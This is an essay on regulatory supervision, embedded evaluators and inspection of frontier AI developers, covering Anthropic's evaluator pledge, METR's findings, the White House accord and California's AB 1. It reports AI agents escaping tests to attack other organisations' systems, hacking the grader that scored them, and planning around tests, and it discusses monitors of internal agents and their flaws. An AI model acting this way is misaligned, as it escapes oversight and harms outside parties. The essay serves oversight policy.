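Under Wills's design, supervisors would start with regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could use internal documents and meetings to follow up on anything that worried them. They would learn about a jump in capability before the company announced it, and about models the company uses only internally.

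At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices between developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* also proposes letting them reverse a release. They could stagger releases too, for example to give hospitals time to fix their software before a model that can find security flaws became widely available. Revoking a licence would be about as drastic as the export ban on ZTE, so supervisors would probably rely on their milder powers.

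According to the article, supervision must be necessary, able to achieve its objective, and worth the danger of giving officials discretion. Wills argues that it is necessary because rigid rules for AI would soon be out of date and lawsuits are poorly suited to harms that affect a whole society. Many of the worst risks were still speculative when Wills wrote in 2025, and Wills saw this as a reason to gather information first and impose strict rules later. Some of those risks are less speculative now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test and attacked another company.

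It is harder to show that supervision would work. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had information and authority but still acted too late. Supervisors at an AI company would have the same powers but understand the hazard less well.

To limit regulatory capture, the article proposes rotating supervisors between companies at least every five years and requiring them to wait several years before working for a company they had supervised. Agencies could also review one another's supervisors, hire people with different outlooks and assign someone to argue against each team's conclusions. That last measure might have helped at the New York Fed, where staff feared contradicting their superiors.

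Rotation and waiting periods work badly together in a small industry. An engineer who had supervised three frontier developers could not work for any of them for years, and many engineers would not take the job on those terms. The government could reduce the problem by paying former supervisors during part of the wait.

### Choosing which companies to supervise

A threshold based on computing power is easy to write into a statute but may miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power after a user asks a question, in September 2024, the month of the bill's veto. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics,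 but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Companies could also dispute what counts towards the total, for example whether it includes failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies according to how much they spend on AI research or computing power, as California's ASSURE Act would. They take no position on what the law should require of those companies. But a spending threshold suits on-site supervision because it brings everything a company does under the law, including its protection against theft and sabotage by insiders, which no test of a model would reveal. Wills's ban could use the same threshold.

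### Continuous attention from a dedicated team

Supervisors with broad powers could still visit only twice a year. The argument for giving each developer its own team, and having that team watch all year, depends on five conditions. Three of them concern whether constant attention would help:

- **Gaming.** AI developers have enough money at stake to exploit predictable reporting requirements, as banks have done.
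- **Complexity.** Outsiders struggle to understand a large AI company, and even its own researchers do not fully understand its models. What a dedicated team learns could also help the government write better laws.
- **Speed.** While a developer uses an unreleased model in its own research, the model could sabotage the training of its successor, escape or fall into a thief's hands before the next inspection.

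The other two concern cost. A dedicated team is justified only if an accident could be very expensive, and the number of companies has to be small. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. If each had 15 to 20 supervisors, as the largest banks did in 2014, the government would need between 75 and 200 people. If many more companies became able to train dangerous models, the government could keep full teams at the largest and examine the others less often.

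Nuclear plants and large banks broadly meet these conditions, but that does not prove that supervising them is worth the cost. Voters' fear of nuclear accidents may explain the resident inspectors just as well as a cost-benefit calculation does. Of these conditions, speed is the strongest reason to station supervisors in AI companies, because an annual audit could miss the entire time a model is used internally.

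Even a dedicated team of supervisors would depend on the company to organise the company's records, and employees could still reach agreements in unrecorded conversations. Financial firms forbid staff to discuss work on personal messaging services, so that work messages stay on systems where supervisors can read them later. AI companies could adopt the same rule.

Like bank supervisors, the team would spend most of its time reading reports, including alerts from the company's monitoring of its AI agents. Occasionally it would study one subject closely. It might read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, test a version that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, or search training data for signs of tampering. It would seldom need to see the training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive.

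Supervisors could do most of this remotely. They would need to be at the company mainly for work on a model's weights, so that the government did not have to keep its own copy.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes inspectors in AI companies for a different purpose: they would check that the United States and China were both keeping an agreement to slow AI development. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They published the plan in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for international work on ways to pace the technology.

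Choussat and Khoja argue that the United States and China could already verify a slowdown by using human inspectors. Sceptics say verification would require new technology, such as chip monitoring that resists tampering and reveals no trade secrets. Under the proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would enter each other's AI companies and data centres, question employees and examine equipment. They would have read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code repositories and records of how the company uses its computing power. They would see about as much as the company's head of security does, but could not operate anything.

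The inspectors' most important task would be to prevent AI systems from designing more capable successors with little human involvement. They would first check whether the company was using its largest computing jobs to make its models more capable. They could also check how long AI agents work on their own, how much computing power the company uses to run its own models, and whether an AI system had started a training run or authorised a release.

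An agreement could also limit post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model skills and behaviour. Inspectors would measure the model's abilities before and after this stage and examine what the training data was meant to teach. They might allow training in medicine or in resisting misuse while forbidding other kinds. They could also check that certain data centres could run models but not train them, and that the company could shut its AI systems down quickly.

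Choussat and Khoja suggest that detecting forbidden training may be "largely trivial". That is plausible for a very large training run, which uses thousands of chips and leaves records throughout the company. Smaller research projects would be harder to classify. Training a model to write better software could serve customers or speed up the company's own AI research, and the logs might look the same in both cases. Similarly, the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about every sign of the leak but did not realise what the signs meant.

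The inspectors would also face far more material than they could read. Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, could search it for possible violations. Outside agents would be better, since the company's own might be among the systems under investigation.

### Foreign inspectors and trade secrets

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would make little difference to the companies' secrecy, because their secrets already leak. Employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign government can also bribe or threaten an insider, hack a network or tamper with hardware before delivery. Lohn (2026) gave this view some support in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, describing many AI developers as "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

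An inspector could legally search nearly everything, while a spy usually gets fragments and risks being caught. Companies can improve their defences against spies, but a treaty that let inspectors in would undo much of the benefit. A foreign government might even learn from the code repositories how to break in and steal a model's weights.

Cold War inspectors saw much less. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could check trucks for banned missiles without reading a factory's research.

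Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds a similar pattern in 99 inspection arrangements between 1959 and 2015. Countries that inspected each other concentrated on particular items, while international bodies had access to broader areas. Whole-Lab Inspection would give a rival's inspectors the broad access that countries have more often granted to a neutral body.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose such a body for a treaty with many members. It would rely mainly on remote monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and would send inspectors to the largest sites or wherever the data looked suspicious. An unusual rise in computing could trigger an inspection automatically, because countries have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally. A neutral inspector could report that a company had exceeded a limit without telling its rivals how its models worked.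 Some inspectors might still spy for their own governments, but no government would be entitled to the files. Using neutral inspectors in a treaty between only two countries would probably break with tradition, since countries used their own in 95 percent of past bilateral arrangements.

Inspectors inside known companies would not find a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose searching for one by counting chips. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so auditors could compare production and sales records with the computing power each country had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use. This could reveal missing chips, but not what a closed military site was doing with them.

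Choussat and Khoja suggest that if one country refused access, the other could still slow its progress through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Elsewhere they warn that retaliatory sabotage could spiral into a broader conflict. An agreement that relied on this threat could therefore cause the kind of crisis it was meant to prevent.

Whole-Lab Inspection would be easier to start within one country. Domestic inspectors could still leak secrets or attract hackers, but the government could prosecute them for leaking and require them to use the company's secure devices.

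### Certification by competing private bodies

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private bodies as the main alternative to a government regulator. The government would authorise and oversee several of them. A developer that chose to meet one body's standards would receive a certificate and protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

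The broader idea is a "regulatory market". *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses it alongside official registers of frontier models and AI agents. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says a few states, including California, have adopted a version of private verification.

Ball's objections to a central regulator are partly political. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could all lose business to AI, might press the regulator to slow AI development or to require a licensed professional to check AI's work. Congress might also leave the regulator short of money, as Ball says it has done with the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Private bodies could raise their own funds, adopt new technology sooner and try different methods.

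Competition could also make certifiers lenient, since developers would choose among them. Ball's safeguards against this include government oversight of the certifiers. But officials would need considerable expertise to tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one, so private certification would still require a capable agency.

The incentive to join also has little to do with the risks that most justify on-site supervision. The protection Ball proposes covers misuse by customers, not accidents inside the company. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped a test and began defrauding people, and the escape in July 2026 was a similar accident. A developer that kept its most dangerous models for internal use would gain little from a certificate and could decline to seek one.

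Private contracts have a similar weakness. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company facing an order to stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should insist on supervision before doing business with a developer. This would pressure companies that need outside money or computing power, but the paper concludes that durable oversight requires a law with licences, compulsory reports and penalties.

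### Outside evaluators with government backing

Leicht wants the government to insist that developers admit evaluators, but would leave the evaluation to outside organisations. A few evaluators would stay at each company all year. They would have access to its internal chat and logs, have the right to request meetings with executives, and investigate incidents. They could not stop anything themselves, but if they saw an imminent danger, they could call an official with the power to intervene.

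Leicht argues that the government does not have enough experts, while organisations such as METR do. Several agencies also want control of AI policy, and expertise built at one could go to waste if another wins, whereas outside evaluators could work for whichever agency ends up in charge. These evaluators also know the developers' safety teams, who might stop talking freely if intelligence officials were involved.

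Leicht considers it too intrusive for government officials to have permanent access to AI companies, and points to the Chinese Communist Party's involvement in the daily work of companies as a warning. Using outside evaluators instead does not fully answer this concern, because evaluators who must report whatever the White House asks for would give it much the same information as officials would. They would probably also count as agents of the state under the Fourth Amendment. Using outside evaluators protects companies only if a law or contract limits what the government can ask them to find out.

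Evaluators could also be too lenient because of their good relations with developers. Leicht expects a government mandate to reduce this risk, because evaluators would no longer depend on an invitation, but accepts that officials would still have to oversee the evaluators. There are also too few suitable organisations. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job and says Apollo Research is approaching that level. If one organisation did all the work, a mistake in its methods could affect every developer.

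### Finding qualified supervisors

Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Wills replies that government can offer public service and real decision-making power instead. Some evidence suggests that this works. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, acknowledged in 2025 that the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable experts.

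The government could also pay supervisors more. Even at $1 million each, 200 supervisors would cost $200 million a year in salaries, which developers could cover through fees, as banks do. The agency would need an exemption from normal public pay scales, and legislators might find it hard to defend paying supervisors more than the president.

Keeping supervisors' knowledge current may be as hard as hiring them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997. An engineer who spent five years only reading other people's reports would fall behind, so supervisors would need time and computing power to do their own research.

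### Supervising without an agreed measure of safety

AI has no risk measure that experts accept, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage and banks can estimate how much they might lose on a bad day. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that experts disagree about how to measure dangerous properties in a model, and even about which properties should cause alarm.

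Supporters of supervision see this as an argument in its favour. A fixed rule needs a measure from the start, while a supervisor can ask how the company decided that a model was safe and investigate if the answer is weak. What supervisors learn could also help the government develop better measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing this uncertainty is perhaps the most important task of AI regulation for now.

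This is a good reason to give supervisors access, but it also makes their power to order a stop harder to use. Silicon Valley Bank's managers dismissed a shortfall as "operational", even though banking has much clearer measures than AI does. An AI company could dispute almost any warning. Supervisors could require the company to state before training which test results would make it pause, and hold it to that commitment. The company might set a lenient limit, but supervisors could compare it with other developers' limits.

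Tests of AI can also mislead in a way that tests of a pipe cannot. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the system being tested can read the test and plan around it. Supervisors would therefore need records of how a model behaves in ordinary work as well as its test results.

### Mission creep

Supervisors who can read an AI company's files would be useful to officials concerned with privacy, discrimination or copyright. Legislators might keep giving the supervisors new duties until little time was left for catastrophic risks. The interest groups that worry Ball would also make requests.

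Wills would restrict supervisors to the most serious risks and leave other problems to other regulators. This works only if those regulators can deal with those problems. If nobody else can investigate discrimination by an AI system, for example, legislators will turn to the supervisors, who already have access.

A mandate can also be too narrow, as PG&E's probation showed. A law for AI should therefore define the supervisors' task by the severity of the possible harm rather than by a list of known dangers, which may soon be out of date.

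### Power in the hands of the executive

Supervisors who can delay a model could use that power to punish a company that has criticised the president, or to help a competitor. A hint that the next review would take longer could be enough, without an order.

Leicht's plan carries this risk from the start because it could begin without a law. The White House would tell developers it wanted them to admit evaluators, and they would probably comply to avoid a worse response. Leicht doubts that governing this way is strictly constitutional and calls it objectionable, but does not expect Congress to act in time. The plan would then move towards formal contracts, perhaps a government-backed industry body, and eventually legislation.

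Leicht's defence is that the status quo also concentrates power, because a handful of companies make decisions whose consequences everyone else has to live with. That justifies public oversight only within legal limits. An informal demand from the White House gives a company no clear decision to challenge in court, and a later president could drop the arrangement as easily as the current one created it.

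Under a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accredited private verifiers would check developers under government supervision. The government would go to court to halt a system's development, internal use or release. Officials would have to give a judge their reasons, and the company could respond. Court proceedings may be too slow when a model is already attacking other computers, so a statute could let supervisors order a stop that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it.

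## Evaluators that AI companies have agreed to host

American AI companies began letting evaluators in before any law required it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outsiders desks in its offices, and later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks either promise faces no set penalty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

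Anthropic's pledge followed the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the essay that announced the pledge, Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

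Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Other companies besides OpenAI have had the same underlying problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident.

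The essay's second reason for alarm is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. Outsiders cannot easily measure this from the models a company sells, because much of the evidence is in the company's research records.

Public pressure also played a part. Amodei published the essay on 12 September, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, suggests that the plan might last because it could keep legislators away from the companies. But Ough also recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

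### What Anthropic promised

Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. The description of their role doesn't include the power to halt a training run or a release.

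According to Ough, Anthropic promised the evaluators desks, access badges and access to its training and safety procedures. They could publish their key findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's editorial control. They could also publish what access Anthropic had given or refused them, so even if they could not see a file, they could tell the public that it existed.

The terms Anthropic announced in October contain a large exception. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within categories defined in advance. Anthropic also decides whether a passage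 belongs in one of those categories.

The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. That is right about their conclusions but overstated about their evidence, because Anthropic itself settles disputes over redactions. ZTE, by contrast, had to take its disputes with the compliance coordinator to the Commerce Department. Anthropic could let someone both sides trust read the contested passages and decide, which would protect real secrets without leaving the decision to the company.

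### The evaluators and their access

The six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture. In October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face three months earlier, so it would have good reason to take the risk seriously, although it is also part of the AI industry.

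Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead its work. Anthropic says this will include attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

Access and money do not guarantee a reliable evaluation. On the day Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, told a technology conference that reviewers also need the right expertise and consistent methods, because otherwise nobody can compare their results. Repeating a test may require the model's weights. Evaluators may also need to test the software around a model, because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who can read every safety report but cannot run the model may therefore be unable to check the reports'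 main results.

### METR's first results

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November, one of which estimates how much faster the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

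METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On its main measurement, an index that combines many test scores, progress had become 1.9 times as fast. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or its models were less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

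In the other document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR checks what the company told the public in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could make this criticism because it had read the private version of the report. In public, Anthropic had said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered this more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"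 would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement hid how close the estimate was to the threshold, though it was not false. An annual auditor with a checklist might have accepted it. An evaluator who could compare the statement with the internal version found and published the difference. This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's arrangement can reveal more than a company's own reports.

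### What Anthropic withheld

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's account confirms this but makes the pledge look less new, because METR began its assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's first essay and two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access. The assessment finished on 29 October, so its results mostly show what METR could do under an arrangement that already existed.

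They also show how much Anthropic still controlled. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. A bank cannot cancel an examiner's question in this way. The check would have helped test whether Anthropic is as unusually committed to safety as it presents itself to be.

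The evidence Anthropic redacted from the assessment included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. Without seeing it, readers cannot judge whether METR's interpretation was reasonable.

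Some of the redactions may have been justified. Evidence about what makes AI research faster could help a competitor speed up its own, and Amodei wants to slow the race. But that reason would justify redacting almost anything interesting in a study of accelerating research. METR limited the damage by publishing a table of the subjects it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed the dropped check, so the right to report missing access worked as Amodei had promised.

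### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which has merged with his AI company xAI, expressed support for Amodei's plan within hours. Both said they were willing to meet him and the leaders of other frontier developers.

OpenAI had already admitted outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research spent six days in its offices looking into the Hugging Face attack. The two groups also carried out a three-week exercise on the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

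These investigations gave outsiders a detailed look at particular failures. Unlike the arrangement Anthropic pledged, they began with a defined question and ended once the investigators had answered it. An evaluator who stays can check three months later whether the company's repairs still work.

Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House accord. The signatories agreed to less than Amodei asked for. A company can satisfy the accord by hiring an outside auditor who visits occasionally, without giving anyone a desk or an account on its systems.

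### The White House accord

President Trump and the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". It says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
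2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the internal teams and the outside auditor.

This follows the ordinary structure of corporate auditing. On-site agents often fail because their warnings reach only the managers who caused the problem. An auditor who reports directly to independent directors could help by going around those managers. But the directors still work for the company, and the accord does not require anyone to send the auditor's report to the government or publish it.

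Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it says legislators might eventually turn its measures into law.

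It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates on 3 December.

| Date | What each company is to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
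| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to review its compliance |

The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the commitments are modest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, let the auditor start in spring and still keep its promise. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, since a company need only "aim" to hold it.

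The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check against. Because each company sets its own standards, an auditor could correctly report that a company meets a standard that is far too low. The task force could reduce this risk by asking all six companies to publish their standards on the same day, so that outsiders could compare them.

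The promises may be partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned. That power would not address a lenient auditor or a narrow audit.

### The federal testing center

The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within its standards agency, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The institute began without legal power to demand a model or enter a company's offices, so it needed the companies' consent, much as METR does.

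The Center for AI Standards and Innovation may not be fully independent, because it answers to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the center that name and the additional task of defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The center continued to evaluate models for security risks. But Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to change its mission, and a later secretary could change it again or discourage an evaluation that would embarrass a favoured company.

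The institute's limited staff and budget are a more practical problem. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of $200 million a year on evaluation, 20 times that amount. Permanent teams at five or more developers would need far more people and money than the institute started with.

None of the December commitments gives the center a role. It could still check the private auditors' work by repeating a sample of their tests, which would take far fewer staff than putting a team in every company. To do this, it would need guaranteed access to the models and a director the Commerce Secretary could not fire over an unwelcome result.

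### Companies that choose their own watchers

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, rejects Amodei's comparison with banking. He objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that monitoring fails without the threat of serious penalties. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Andersen depended on the client whose accounts it was supposed to question.

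Karpf also expects the industry to capture the evaluators, whether or not their pay matches that of company employees. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much while doing similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job there.

METR's assessment provides some evidence for this worry. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR handled the conflict well, but it arose during one of the first assessments of this kind. The access agreement could easily ban job offers during an assessment and for a year afterwards, and ZTE accepted a much longer ban on hiring its coordinator.

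Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw, because auditors generally cannot examine people they have lived with or dated.

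The complaint about authority is correct, because Anthropic can withdraw any access it has granted. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The complaint about staffing is also fair. Six people cannot watch all of Anthropic, and even with about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, the bank regulator missed the London Whale.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR took no money from Anthropic, contradicted the company's public report and disclosed the dropped check, so it acted more independently than Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Friendships may still have softened its judgement in ways nobody can see. Accenture's independence is more doubtful, because Anthropic pays it and its main business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services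 based on Claude, so a harsh report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism in principle. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An earlier Anthropic proposal for legislation went further. The Decoder reports that the proposal would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies. This was meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient evaluator.

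Anthropic chose its current evaluators itself because no public body exists to assign them. Even without a law, it could ask a panel of outside experts to select its next evaluator from several qualified organisations, and agree in advance to publish a reason if it rejects the panel's choice.

### Working practice before a law

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, offers a different reason for starting now. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" AI safety is premature. Most of the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and no settled method can measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on safety tests may only mean that training has taught a model to do well on the tests.

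Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about a risk and looking for evidence inside the company. If they publish the evidence, companies can learn from one another without sharing it privately, which is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, can help decide what standards the industry should meet. Publication also lets others check the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by using a friendly evaluator.

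This answers part of Karpf's objection, because readers do not have to trust an evaluator's independence if they can examine the evidence. METR came close to this with its Hugging Face report, which described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as its writers can. The assessment of Anthropic falls well short of this standard, because readers have to take METR's word on the most important evidence.

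The difference suggests a workable rule that gives more protection to details of how a company makes its models more capable than to details of how it monitors them or how a safety test failed. Companies could publish details of monitoring and failed tests by default, after fixing any flaw an attacker might exploit, and have to justify each exception. Under this rule, much of the evidence about Anthropic's acceleration might stay private, but the compute check would have been hard to cancel, since a rough percentage reveals little about how to train a model.

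Experience also helps legislators write better laws. The government tried out resident nuclear inspectors for two years before it made them permanent, and evaluators are now gaining similar experience with redactions, job offers and changes to the scope of their work. But legislators may copy a voluntary trial's bad practices into a later statute, for example if METR has to be careful about criticising its host and Anthropic's control over redactions becomes normal. And because the trial includes only companies that agreed to take part, legislators can learn little from it about supervising a company that does not want to cooperate.

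Amodei now wants legislation, and the November essay proposes five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. California's AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators.

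## California's bill for evaluators assigned by the state

A California bill would have the state assign evaluators to every large frontier developer, whereas Anthropic chose its own. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 as AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would also let a state agency order a company to stop training or using a model.

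### What SB 53 left to the companies

AB 1 amends SB 53, which grew out of a failed attempt at a stricter law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a different framework, according to the analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which Bauer-Kahan chaired.

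*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, explains that the law relies on AI companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence because they have most of the relevant expertise, while public bodies check their claims. But SB 53 does not place anyone inside the companies to do the checking.

The law's definitions also let companies leave some serious accidents unreported. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025). It counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt or killed, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially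 greater risk of catastrophe. A company could conclude in good faith that the attack met neither test. The state would then hear about the near miss only if the company volunteered the information, even though near misses are likely to be the best warning it gets.

AB 1 would expand the definition to cover incidents like those of summer 2026 and would change most of the law's thresholds and deadlines. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill, gives the new computing threshold, and the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan gives the spending threshold and reporting deadlines.

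| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| Companies with the strictest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
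| Outsiders stationed in the company | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Stop power | None | Emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services |

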